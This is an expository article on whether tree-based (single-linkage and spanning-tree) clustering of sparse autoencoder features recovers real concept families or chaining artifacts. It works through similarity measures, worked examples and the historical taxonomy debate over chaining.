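# Whether tree-based clustering of sparse autoencoder features finds real concept families or chaining artifacts

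## Sparse autoencoder features and what a concept family would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, and many are closely related. For example, one may respond to algebra, another to geometry, and another to mathematical writing in general. Researchers therefore sort features into families, often with methods that build a tree or follow links from one feature to the next. These methods return groups for any input, even random numbers, so a neat group is weak evidence by itself that the model has a matching family of concepts.

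### Encoder, decoder and dictionary

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual positions in that list, called neurons, rarely have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It proposes that this happens because of superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction across many neurons and only a few features are active at once.

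An SAE tries to recover those directions. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, an encoder turns the activation vector $a$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training. The function $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ belongs to one feature (some papers say "latent") and measures how strongly that feature is active on the token. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a feature's decoder direction, the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction when active. The full set of features is the dictionary.

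Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature activations, $\|a-\hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The popular TopK design drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

A toy case shows the effect of the penalty on total activity. The activation vector is (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features: "red" with direction (1, 0), "triangle" with direction (0, 1), and "red triangle" with direction (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offsets, the raw scores are −1, −2 and 5, and the ReLU leaves 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the original vector exactly. Activating "red" at 3 and "triangle" at 4 would reconstruct the vector equally well, but with a total activity of 7 instead of 5. Training therefore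 favours the combined feature, even where a person would prefer the two simple ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same red triangle to illustrate this problem, known as feature composition.

### How far to trust a single feature

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other run. They concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses. This makes it harder to believe the 2023 conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features".

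In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more overlap between runs. They trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each on GPT-2, an older model, and the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The two results are compatible because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule and also found that overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow.

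Gerasimov and colleagues also looked more closely at the features that almost never reappeared across runs. Together, these features spanned much the same region of activation space in each run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly summarizes the earlier literature as showing that features differ by seed while the spaces they span stay similar. One possible reason, from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues' *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), is that some concepts lie along curves, and many different sets of features can cover the same curve equally well. A family could then be more stable than any of its members, but this remains a hope, because sharing a region is a much weaker condition than sharing a family.

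*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real language models, the paper compared ordinary SAEs with restricted versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values, or whose decoder was kept close to its random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Trained features aren't necessarily random, since each restricted version still learned something in its remaining parts, but the result does mean that a plausible label is weak evidence that a feature is a real unit of the model.

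### Why features need grouping

Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 features, which are ordinary sizes today. The smaller one has about 2.7 billion pairs of features, and nothing in the training objective puts related features next to each other. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that a large unordered feature space is hard to navigate, and that anyone who wants to change how a model treats a broad concept has to find and adjust many features at once. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

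Grouping features may also be necessary to interpret them correctly. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one feature fires on cold weather and another on extreme heat. Labels for the individual features would be accurate, but they wouldn't show that the model represents temperature as a range.

### Splitting and absorption

Many related features arise because a larger dictionary makes finer distinctions. Chanin and colleagues describe, for example, a "math" feature that splits into "algebra" and "geometry" as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues named this "feature splitting". Their example was base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, of which one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that encode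 ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe splitting in terms of sets. The inputs that activate the broad feature are roughly the union of the inputs that activate the narrow ones, and the narrow sets hardly overlap, because overlap would mean more active features and so less sparsity. If "algebra" and "geometry" seldom fire on the same token, a method that groups features by co-activation (two features active on the same token, document or image) may miss their relationship when applied to tokens, although it might find it when applied to whole documents. A method that compares decoder directions is more likely to group them, since Bricken and colleagues found that similar features tend to point in similar directions.

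Absorption is a related failure, in which a general feature does not fire where a more specific feature has replaced it. Suppose the dictionary keeps a "math" feature and also has an "algebra" feature. Every algebra token is a mathematical token, so both features should fire on it. The SAE can activate fewer features by adding the "math" direction to the decoder direction of "algebra" and silencing "math" whenever "algebra" fires. The "math" feature then responds to mathematics except algebra, but its label does not show the exception.

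Chanin and colleagues found a real case of absorption in which a feature that responded to tokens beginning with S did not fire on "short", and a feature for the word "short" fired instead. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They also reproduced absorption in a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could fire only alongside another.

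Absorption disturbs both kinds of similarity that researchers use for grouping. It removes co-activation between a parent and its child, which harms any tree built on co-activation. It also pulls their decoder directions together. In the toy case, the child's direction becomes the sum of two directions at right angles, so its cosine similarity with the parent (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) rises from 0 to about 0.7. The overlap can be much smaller in practice. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", though its strong activation compensated for the small overlap.

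### From similarities to groups

Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity. Hierarchical clustering starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. A dendrogram is a tree diagram that shows the level at which each merge happened. Linkage rules define the similarity between two groups by comparing pairs of features, one from each group. Single linkage uses the most similar pair, complete linkage uses the least similar pair, and average linkage uses the mean similarity over all pairs.

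Single linkage is the permissive method, because it can merge two clusters on the strength of one similar pair of items. It is closely related to the spanning tree, a set of links that joins all items without a loop. It is also prone to chaining, in which a series of small steps joins items that have little in common. Whether chaining is a fault depends on what kind of family one expects to find.

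### Three things a family might be

The simplest candidate for a concept family is a compact group, in which every member resembles every other. The base64 features and the Arabic script features both look like compact groups, since each set formed a tight cluster when Bricken and colleagues mapped the decoder directions of three dictionaries together. If such a group is well separated from other features, all three linkage rules should find it. Under this definition, a long chain with dissimilar ends would be an error.

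Another arrangement is a parent feature with more specific children, such as Grandien and colleagues' example of "tennis" with "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" below it. The relation has a direction, because a racket implies tennis more reliably than tennis implies a racket. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a tree built from it can group the three features without showing which is the parent. A child may also have several parents. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their mathematics features both split and merged from one dictionary size to the next, in a pattern "more complex than a tree". Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue on similar grounds that allowing each feature only one parent is too restrictive. They warn that adding more links does not solve the problem, because co-activation and similar decoder directions can both suggest parents that are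 not there.

A concept family can also be a continuous range, where neighbours resemble each other but the ends may not. The days of the week are the standard example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, clustered decoder directions and found groups whose reconstructions placed the seven days in order around a circle. One of their methods linked features whose similarity was above a threshold, then took the connected components, which are sets of features joined by some path of links. Chaining like this is reasonable for a range. Cold weather and extreme heat belong to one family because the temperatures between them connect them, and a method that did not chain would split that family.

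*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between two days on the weekday circle represent anything in the model. Naming a clock time moved a weekday's position by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days sat 44 to 60 degrees apart, and weekdays in natural text did not fill the gaps. The days seem to be seven separate states in a circular order. They can still form a family, but a smooth shape on a plot does not prove that the concept is continuous.

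### A working standard for a real family

Researchers have not agreed on what would make any of these families real. Grandien and colleagues found no agreed requirements for a meaningful hierarchy of features, and Zhang and colleagues note that most discussions never formally define "concept". As a provisional standard, a family counts as real if it survives changes of method, threshold and training seed, exceeds what a null model produces, and has members that share a property that was not used to form it.

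Whether a family should survive a change of clustering method depends on its structure. Complete linkage will break up a long range, which counts against a supposed compact group but not against a supposed range, so researchers should say in advance which kind of family they are testing for. Individual features often fail to reappear when an SAE is trained from a different seed, so a fairer test is whether a second SAE contains a group that covers the same inputs or spans a similar space. Grandien and colleagues built hierarchies from three seeds and got nearly the same number of features each time (2,120 on average for the TopK design, with a standard deviation of 42), but similar counts don't show that the same families reappeared.

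A null model is artificial data that keep simple properties of the real data, such as how often each feature fires, but contain no families. Running the same clustering on these data shows how large and tidy a group can get by chance. The frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues could serve a similar purpose for groups based on decoder direction, because random directions should contain no real families. They are less suitable for groups based on co-activation, because the features still fire on real text, which has real topics.

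Evidence that a group of features is a concept family should come from something other than the measure used to form the group. If features were grouped by the similarity of their decoder directions, that similarity is not further evidence for the group. Similarity in the texts that activate them, or in their effects on the model's predictions, would be. Bricken and colleagues checked single features against their effects on predictions because SAE training doesn't use those effects.

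Naming the property that a family's members share also helps. In an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, Grandien and colleagues found a feature for "pool" whose children covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These children form a convincing family of things that share an English word, but not of scenes that look similar.

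## How a spanning tree turns similarities into clusters

A spanning tree is built only from a table with one similarity for each pair of features, so anything about the features that the similarity doesn't measure has no effect on the resulting families.

### Measuring the similarity of two features

The simplest measure compares decoder directions. For features $i$ and $j$ with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the cosine similarity is

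$$\cos(i,j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Researchers can compute the similarity between two features' directions from the SAE's weights alone, without running any text through the model. The measure therefore doesn't reflect when or how often the features fire, so "algebra" and "geometry" can score as similar even if they seldom fire together. It can also miss a relationship, since Bhalla and colleagues note that features covering neighbouring parts of one range need not have similar directions.

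Most other measures count co-activations. Suppose a researcher runs $N$ tokens through the model, and feature $i$ fires on $n_i$ of them, feature $j$ on $n_j$, and both on $n_{ij}$. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, define Jaccard overlap and the phi coefficient, which in this notation are

$$J=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}},\qquad \phi=\frac{N n_{ij}-n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}$$

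Jaccard overlap is the share of tokens on which both features fire, out of those on which at least one does. It penalises any difference in frequency, so a general feature scores low with a specific one even if the general feature fires whenever the specific one does. Phi is the correlation between the two features' on/off signals, and it is 0 when they fire together as often as expected by chance.

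A third measure is the conditional probability of firing, $P(j\mid i)=n_{ij}/n_i$, which is the share of $i$'s tokens on which $j$ also fires, regardless of how often $j$ fires elsewhere. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a maximum spanning tree from this measure. None of the three measures uses activation strength, and none gives a positive score to two features that never fire together.

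These measures can give very different results when one feature is very frequent. The table uses a sample of 10,000 tokens and compares a rare feature, which fires on 1% of them, with a related feature that is equally rare and with two features that each fire on 50%.

| Partner of the rare feature | Tokens it fires on | Shared tokens | Jaccard | Phi | Probability of partner, given rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
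| Related and rare | 100 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Unrelated and frequent | 5,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Frequent, always fires with the rare feature | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The unrelated frequent feature fires alongside the rare one on 50 tokens by chance, which gives it a higher conditional probability than the related feature. Jaccard and phi both rank the related feature higher. In the last row, phi is only 0.10 even though the frequent feature fires on every one of the rare feature's tokens, because the two firing rates are so different. A broad parent feature could therefore look almost unrelated to its child under phi. Decoder cosine does not depend on firing rates, so it could take any value in any row.

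Conditional probability also depends on the order of the pair. The unrelated frequent feature fires on 50% of the rare feature's tokens, but the rare feature fires on only 1% of the frequent feature's tokens. An undirected tree needs a single number for each pair, so researchers must combine the two probabilities or choose one. Choosing the larger gives the overlap coefficient, $n_{ij}/\min(n_i,n_j)$, which again favours very frequent features.

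Another option is to compare the explanations a language model writes for each feature. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for Concept Explorer, a tool for browsing 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2. For each feature, they collected the 16 passages that activated it most strongly, had GPT-5 mini write a short explanation, and turned the explanation into a vector with a text-embedding model. Features with similar explanations then appear close together on a map.

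This measure does not use weak activations or decoder directions, and the labelling procedure can affect the results. The prompt marked each active token with double angle brackets, and several published explanations describe those brackets as if they were part of the concept. Some features may therefore be neighbours on the map because of the prompt.

None of these measures is clearly best. Li and colleagues compared five co-activation measures on an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. They counted two features as co-active if both fired within the same 256-token passage. Phi produced the groups that best matched the decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues used nine features that they already knew to represent colours, days and temperatures, and found that conditional probability separated the three concepts more cleanly than decoder cosine or the correlation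 of activation strengths.

Li and colleagues tested only nine features and rewarded agreement with decoder directions, which may not be the right target. The choice of similarity measure may also matter less for some purposes. When Grandien and colleagues rebuilt their hierarchies using a form of cosine similarity instead of conditional probability, the main trends stayed the same, although some scores fell.

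### Kruskal's algorithm

Suppose six features, A to F, have the following cosine similarities:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B | | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | | | 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| D | | | | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| E | | | | | 1 | 0.65 |
| F | | | | | | 1 |

The cosines between a set of vectors constrain one another. If the cosine between A and B is 0.80 and the cosine between B and C is 0.70, for example, the angle between A and C is at most about 82 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.13. Six vectors with exactly the cosines in the table above can exist because the full symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues.

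Kruskal's algorithm, which the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published in 1956, builds a spanning tree as follows:

1. Sort all pairs from most similar to least similar.
2. Take the next pair on the list. If no path of kept links already connects the two features, keep the link. Otherwise, discard it, because it would close a loop.
3. Stop when the number of kept links is one less than the number of features.

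On the six features, the algorithm keeps these links:

| Step | Link | Similarity | Groups after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | 0.80 | AB, C, D, E, F |
| 2 | D–E | 0.75 | AB, C, DE, F |
| 3 | B–C | 0.70 | ABC, DE, F |
| 4 | E–F | 0.65 | ABC, DEF |
| 5 | C–D | 0.45 | ABCDEF |

The five strongest links happen to form a tree, so the algorithm discards nothing here. If the A–C similarity had been 0.60 instead of 0.40, that link would have ranked fifth, and the algorithm would have discarded it because A and C were already connected through B.

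The result is a maximum spanning tree, since no other five links that join all six features have a greater total similarity. Converting each similarity $s$ to a distance $d=1-s$ turns it into a minimum spanning tree with the same links. Any other conversion that reverses the order would also work. *Meaningful Clustered Forest* (Tepper, Musé and Almansa, 2011) points out that the groups depend only on the order of the links, not on how much their similarities differ.

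If three features all have a similarity of 0.60 with one another, the tree can keep any two of the three links. The groups at each level are the same whichever two it keeps. Soille and Najman (2012), in *On morphological hierarchical representations for image processing and spatial data clustering*, contrast this with complete linkage, where an arbitrary choice between ties can change the groups. Ties are likely among rare features because their co-activation counts are small whole numbers. A link between two particular features in the tree may therefore depend on how tied links were sorted, even if the group around them does not.

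### Three procedures that give the same groups

The table of steps also describes single linkage, because each step merges the two groups with the most similar pair of members. Gower and Ross, in *Minimum Spanning Trees and Single Linkage Cluster Analysis* (1969), showed that the tree contains everything needed for single-linkage clustering. For any cut level $t$, the following three procedures give the same groups:

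- build the spanning tree, delete every link with a similarity below $t$, and take the pieces that remain;
- build the single-linkage dendrogram and cut it at $t$;
- link every pair of features with a similarity of at least $t$, without building a tree, and take the connected components.

At $t=0.5$, the first procedure deletes C–D and leaves ABC and DEF. The second stops after step 4 and gives the same two groups. The third links A–B, B–C, D–E and E–F, which are the only pairs at or above 0.5, and again finds ABC and DEF.

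This always works. Once single linkage has made every merge at a similarity of $t$ or more, a path of links of at least $t$ connects all the members of each group, because each merge used such a link. No link that strong remains between two groups, because single linkage would have merged them. The groups are therefore the connected components of the threshold graph. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the same links in the same order and discards a link only when a path of links at least as strong already connects its ends. Discarding such a link never splits a component, so the tree has the same components as the full graph at every threshold.

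Researchers may therefore be using single linkage even if they never mention it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines its clusters for the language model Mistral 7B as the connected components of a graph that links decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.5. This is the same as cutting a single-linkage dendrogram at 0.5.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies the same procedure to phi with a threshold of 0.35 and reports four groups of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. A second method, which needs no threshold and looks for groups with unusually many links between their features, put 94.3% of the features in the same groups as the first. This agreement makes it less likely that a few stray links created the groups.

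### The level at which two features join

For distances $d$, the level at which single linkage joins features $x$ and $y$ is

$$u(x,y)=\min_{\text{paths from }x\text{ to }y}\ \ \max_{\text{links }(p,q)\text{ on the path}} d(p,q)$$

This is the minimax path formula. The value $u$ is the length of the longest link on the path whose longest link is shortest. With similarities, the minimum and maximum swap, so the joining level is the similarity of the weakest link on the path whose weakest link is strongest. The values of $u$ form an ultrametric, a distance in which the two largest sides of every triangle are equal.

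Searching all the paths between two points is unnecessary, because none has a shorter longest link than the path through the spanning tree. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Removing the longest link on the tree path between $x$ and $y$ splits the tree into two parts, with $x$ in one and $y$ in the other. Every other path from $x$ to $y$ must cross between these parts. If one crossed by a shorter link, replacing the removed link with that one would give a tree with a smaller total length, which is impossible because the spanning tree already has the smallest total length.

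In the example, the tree path from A to F runs through B, C, D and E. Its weakest link, C–D, has a similarity of 0.45, so A and F join at that level, although their direct similarity is only 0.05. Someone who saw only the dendrogram could easily conclude that A and F were moderately related. The joining level also sets no useful lower bound on the direct similarity. The angles along this path add up to about 237 degrees, which is more than 180, so links of the same strength could connect two features that point in opposite directions.

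The tree can also correct a misleading two-dimensional plot. Gower and Ross drew a tree on a plot of ten island races of shrews. The plot captured 89% of the variance and seemed to separate the Jersey and Sark races from those of the Scilly Islands. But the tree showed that the Jersey and Sark races were both closer to the race on Tresco, one of the Scilly Islands, than to each other. Researchers who plot thousands of SAE features in two dimensions could use the same check.

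### What single linkage guarantees

For a given number of groups, single linkage maximizes the distance between the two closest features in different groups. Laber and Murtinho (2024), in *Optimization of Inter-group Criteria for Clustering with Minimum Size Constraints*, attribute this theorem to a textbook by Kleinberg and Tardos.

The six features show why it holds. When the two groups are ABC and DEF, the most similar pair in different groups is C and D, at 0.45. Any other division into two groups separates the ends of at least one other tree link, and the weakest of those is 0.65, so it puts a more similar pair in different groups. The same argument works for any number of groups $k$, which single linkage forms by cutting the $k-1$ weakest links of the tree.

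Cutting at the widest gap does not always produce useful groups. In the example, making three groups means also cutting E–F, which leaves ABC, DE and a group containing only F. In experiments on ten real datasets, Laber and Murtinho found that single linkage tends to produce very small groups. For an SAE, this could mean one enormous family and many isolated features.

Single linkage is also more consistent than some other linkage rules. If a method finds a group, and the group's members then move closer together while everything else moves further away, one would expect the group to survive. Kuroda and colleagues proved that it does under single linkage, provided that the method merges tied groups at the same time, and that it can disappear under complete, average and Ward linkage (Ward linkage merges the groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups).

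Their example for complete linkage has four relevant items. Items 2 and 3 are 4 apart, item 1 is 6 from both, and item 4 is 5 from item 3 and 8 from the others. Complete linkage first merges 2 with 3 and then adds 1, forming the group {1, 2, 3}. If the distance between 1 and 2 shrinks from 6 to 3, complete linkage instead merges 1 with 2 and then 3 with 4, so {1, 2, 3} never forms.

However, members of the same group are not always similar to each other. In the example, A and C are in the same group even though their similarity (0.40) is lower than that of C and D (0.45), which are in different groups. Lowering the cut to 0.45 would link C and D and so merge the two groups.

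In *New bounds on the cohesion of complete-link and other linkage methods*, Dasgupta and Laber (2024) measure how bad this can get by a group's diameter, the distance between its two least similar members. When single linkage forms $k$ groups, the largest diameter can be on the order of $k$ times that of the best possible division into $k$ groups. Complete linkage can also miss the best division by a factor of order $k$, which is surprising because people choose it for its compact groups.

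The largest complete-linkage diameter is at most $k^{1.59}$ times the smallest achievable average diameter, whereas the largest single-linkage diameter can reach the order of $k^2$ times that average. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often the problem would occur with SAE features. The bounds also assume that the distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third, which is true of the angle between decoder directions but not of one minus their cosine. Single linkage gives the same groups with either distance, so researchers can apply the bounds by measuring diameters in degrees.

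### Cost for tens of thousands of features

A dictionary of $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the dictionary roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The 36,864 features in Concept Explorer form about 680 million pairs. If each decoder direction had 4,096 entries, computing all the cosines would take about 2.8 trillion multiplications, which a current graphics processor can do in seconds. Storing one four-byte number for each pair would take about 2.7 gigabytes.

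Building the tree doesn't require storing all the similarities. Gower and Ross recommended Prim's algorithm, which starts from any one feature and repeatedly adds the strongest link from the tree to a feature outside it. The computer only needs to store the best link found so far between each outside feature and the tree. It calculates each similarity once, uses it and discards it, so memory grows with the number of features rather than the number of pairs. This mattered in 1969, when an earlier program at their research station could handle only 400 objects because it stored the whole distance table.

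Single linkage is still attractive partly because it is fast. According to *Genie* (2022), a spanning tree requires exactly $(n^2-n)/2$ distance calculations, while common algorithms for other linkage rules use up to $3n^2$, or about six times as many. *cuSLINK* (2023), a version for graphics processors, starts from a graph that links each item to its nearest neighbours, rather than from a full table of distances. If this graph has separate pieces, the program adds the shortest links between them before it builds the dendrogram.

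Co-activation measures also require running text through the model, but sparsity keeps the counting manageable. The SAE that Li and colleagues studied averaged 41 active features per token, so each token has about 820 co-active pairs to count, out of roughly 130 million possible pairs.

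## Chaining and the dispute over it in numerical taxonomy

Chaining, the joining of dissimilar items through a run of close intermediates, already occurs in a mild form among the features A to F, where a cut at 0.5 groups A with C through B. One more feature makes it much worse. Suppose a seventh feature, G, has a similarity of 0.55 to both C and D and is less similar to the others:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
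|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Seven vectors with these cosines can exist. At a cut of 0.5, a path now runs from A through B, C, G, D and E to F, so single linkage returns one group of seven instead of ABC and DEF. The original fifteen similarities have not changed. The average similarity between a member of ABC and a member of DEF is still 0.23, and A and F are almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.05.

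Feature composition could produce SAE features like G. In the toy dictionary, "red triangle" has a cosine of 0.6 with "red" and 0.8 with "triangle", so a cut at 0.5 puts all three in one group, even though "red" and "triangle" have a cosine of 0 with each other.

The other linkage rules also react to G, in different ways:

| Linkage rule, cut at 0.5 | Without G | With G |
|---|---|---|
| Single | ABC, DEF | ABCDEFG |
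| Average, if C–G is just under 0.55 | ABC, DEF | ABC, DEF, G |
| Average, if C–G is just over 0.55 | ABC, DEF | AB, CG, DEF |
| Complete | AB, C, DE, F | AB, CG, DE, F |

Average linkage has two rows because of a tie. After A and B merge, C's mean similarity to the pair is (0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 0.55, the same as its similarity to G. A tiny change in the C–G similarity therefore determines whether C joins A and B or joins G. Complete linkage never joins the two ends of the chain at this cut, but it also fails to find ABC or DEF, with or without G.

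### Space contraction

Biologists argued about chaining in the 1960s and 1970s, when numerical taxonomy, the classification of organisms by computer from many measured characters, was new. The microbiologist Peter Sneath had brought single linkage into the field in 1957. In 1967 Lance and Williams, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, described single linkage as "space-contracting".

Their general formula for linkage rules explains the term. Cormack (1971), in *A Review of Classification*, gives the formula for the distance between an item or group $k$ and a new group made from $i$ and $j$:

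$$d_{k(ij)}=\alpha_i d_{ki}+\alpha_j d_{kj}+\beta d_{ij}+\gamma\,|d_{ki}-d_{kj}|$$

For single linkage, both $\alpha$ values are ½, $\beta$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is −½. Complete linkage changes $\gamma$ to +½. Average linkage sets $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0 and weights the two distances by the sizes of the merged groups.

If distance is one minus similarity, A and C are 0.60 apart and B and C are 0.30 apart. Once A and B have merged, C is 0.30 from the pair under single linkage, 0.45 under average linkage and 0.60 under complete linkage. Under single linkage, a group's distance to an outside item can only shrink or stay the same as the group grows, because each new member may be closer to that item than the existing members are. The next item to merge therefore tends to join a large group.

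Lance and Williams also offered a "flexible" rule that lets users adjust how strongly groups attract new members by changing $\beta$. It sets $\gamma$ to 0 and both $\alpha$ values to $(1-\beta)/2$. With $\beta$ at 0.25, C is about 0.39 from the pair AB, closer than under average linkage. With $\beta$ at −0.25, it is about 0.51 away. The rule provides no basis for preferring one value of $\beta$ over another.

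Cormack, a statistician at Edinburgh, complained that nobody had formally defined space contraction or chaining. He thought the "coefficient of chaining" that Williams and colleagues had published in 1966 gave only "spurious precision" to the argument. The coefficient measured how often single items join an existing group instead of starting a new one, not whether the joined items are dissimilar. A compact group can grow one member at a time without containing any dissimilar pair. In the example, G links two established groups of three, which is harmful chaining with little one-at-a-time growth. A staircase-shaped dendrogram is therefore weak evidence that a feature family is an artifact.

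### Jardine and Sibson's conditions

Nicholas Jardine and Robin Sibson treated a clustering method as a function that takes a table of distances and returns a tree, and asked which properties that function should have. Cormack reports two conditions from a 1967 paper by Jardine and colleagues. The function should be well defined, so that one table always gives one tree, and continuous, so that a small change in the table makes only a small change in the tree. Jardine and his colleagues rejected complete linkage because it was not well defined and average linkage because it was not continuous. Single linkage met both conditions.

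Complete linkage is not well defined because of ties, and average linkage can have the same problem, as the tie over feature C shows. A program can fix this by merging all tied groups at once. Martínez-Pérez (2014) notes in *On the properties of α-unchaining single linkage hierarchical clustering* that the results of average and complete linkage then no longer depend on the order of the data. With this fix, average linkage would put A, B, C and G together at the exact tie in the example.

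Merging ties does not make average linkage continuous, because an arbitrarily small change in one similarity can still move a joining level by almost 0.3. If the similarity of C and G is just under 0.55, they stay in different groups until a level of about 0.26. If it is just over 0.55, they join at 0.55, and the level at which B and C join falls from 0.55 to 0.40.

Single linkage can't do this, because its joining levels depend only on the weakest link of the best path. If every similarity in the table changes by at most 0.01, the weakest link on every path changes by at most 0.01, and so does the best of those weakest links, which sets the joining level.

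Researchers who group SAE features have good reason to want continuity. Co-activation counts depend on the sample of text, so the similarities always contain some error, and a tree whose structure changes with that error is hard to interpret. But two things weaken the case for choosing single linkage for its continuity.

Continuity applies to the tree, but many studies of features report only the groups at one cut, and those groups can change abruptly even under single linkage. If the cut is at 0.55 and the similarity of C and G rises from 0.549 to 0.551, single linkage goes from two groups, ABC and DEFG, to one group of seven. The joining levels have hardly changed, but some of them have crossed the cut. This may also explain why Lange and colleagues (1965), quoted by Cormack, found that small changes in similarity produced large changes in the pattern of links in a dendrogram even with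 single linkage.

Continuity must also hold for every possible table, but a researcher has only one. Average linkage is unstable only near ties like the one over C. If the similarity of C and G were 0.45, changing it by 0.01 would not alter the average-linkage groups at 0.5. Cormack objected more strongly that stability "is a property of the data" and not of the algorithm. In his view, Jardine's counterexamples revealed data that nobody should classify, and he was tempted to say that most data are of this kind. His claim about stability goes too far, since the proof above shows that single linkage is stable on any data, unlike average linkage. A researcher can still reasonably use average linkage, change the similarities by a plausible amount of error, and keep the groups that survive.

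In 1970 Sibson added the condition that the groups should depend only on the order of the similarities. Average linkage fails this condition too. Squaring all the similarities in the example keeps their order, and C is grouped with A and B because its mean similarity to them is 0.325, while its similarity to G is 0.3025. Taking square roots also keeps the order, but C is then grouped with G because its similarity to G is 0.742, while its mean similarity to A and B is 0.735.

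Whether this matters depends on what the similarity values measure. Nobody has shown that a cosine of 0.8 between decoder directions represents twice as much relatedness as 0.4, so it would be odd for families to depend on that ratio. But if the values are conditional probabilities, and a feature fires on 70% of one feature's tokens and 40% of another's, the average of 55% has a clear meaning, and a method that uses only the order of the values discards information.

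### The reply from usefulness

Sibson criticized Lance and Williams in the *Computer Journal* in 1971. Lance and Williams replied, with Dale and Clifford, in the same volume, according to the references in Current Contents' *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986). They argued that users should judge a method by how useful its results are, and that mathematical conditions set in advance could not settle the matter. Williams and Lance had written in 1965 that a classification cannot be true or false, "only profitable or unprofitable".

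This position is attractive for work with SAE features. If a researcher wants to steer a model away from a topic, the best family is the one whose features change the model's behaviour on that topic, however the researcher found it. A chained group of seven features would be useless for this purpose if three of them concerned something else, even if the clustering method were provably continuous.

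But the appeal to usefulness needs an independent measure of usefulness. Cormack describes a study that applied a well-known technique to organisms from established groups and placed 12% of them correctly. A modification raised the figure to 60%. The researchers then added features designed to copy the subjective methods behind the established groups, and reached nearly 80%. Cormack concluded that the technique would be useless for an organism that the standard classification had trouble placing. Adjusting a threshold until the feature families look sensible can create the same problem.

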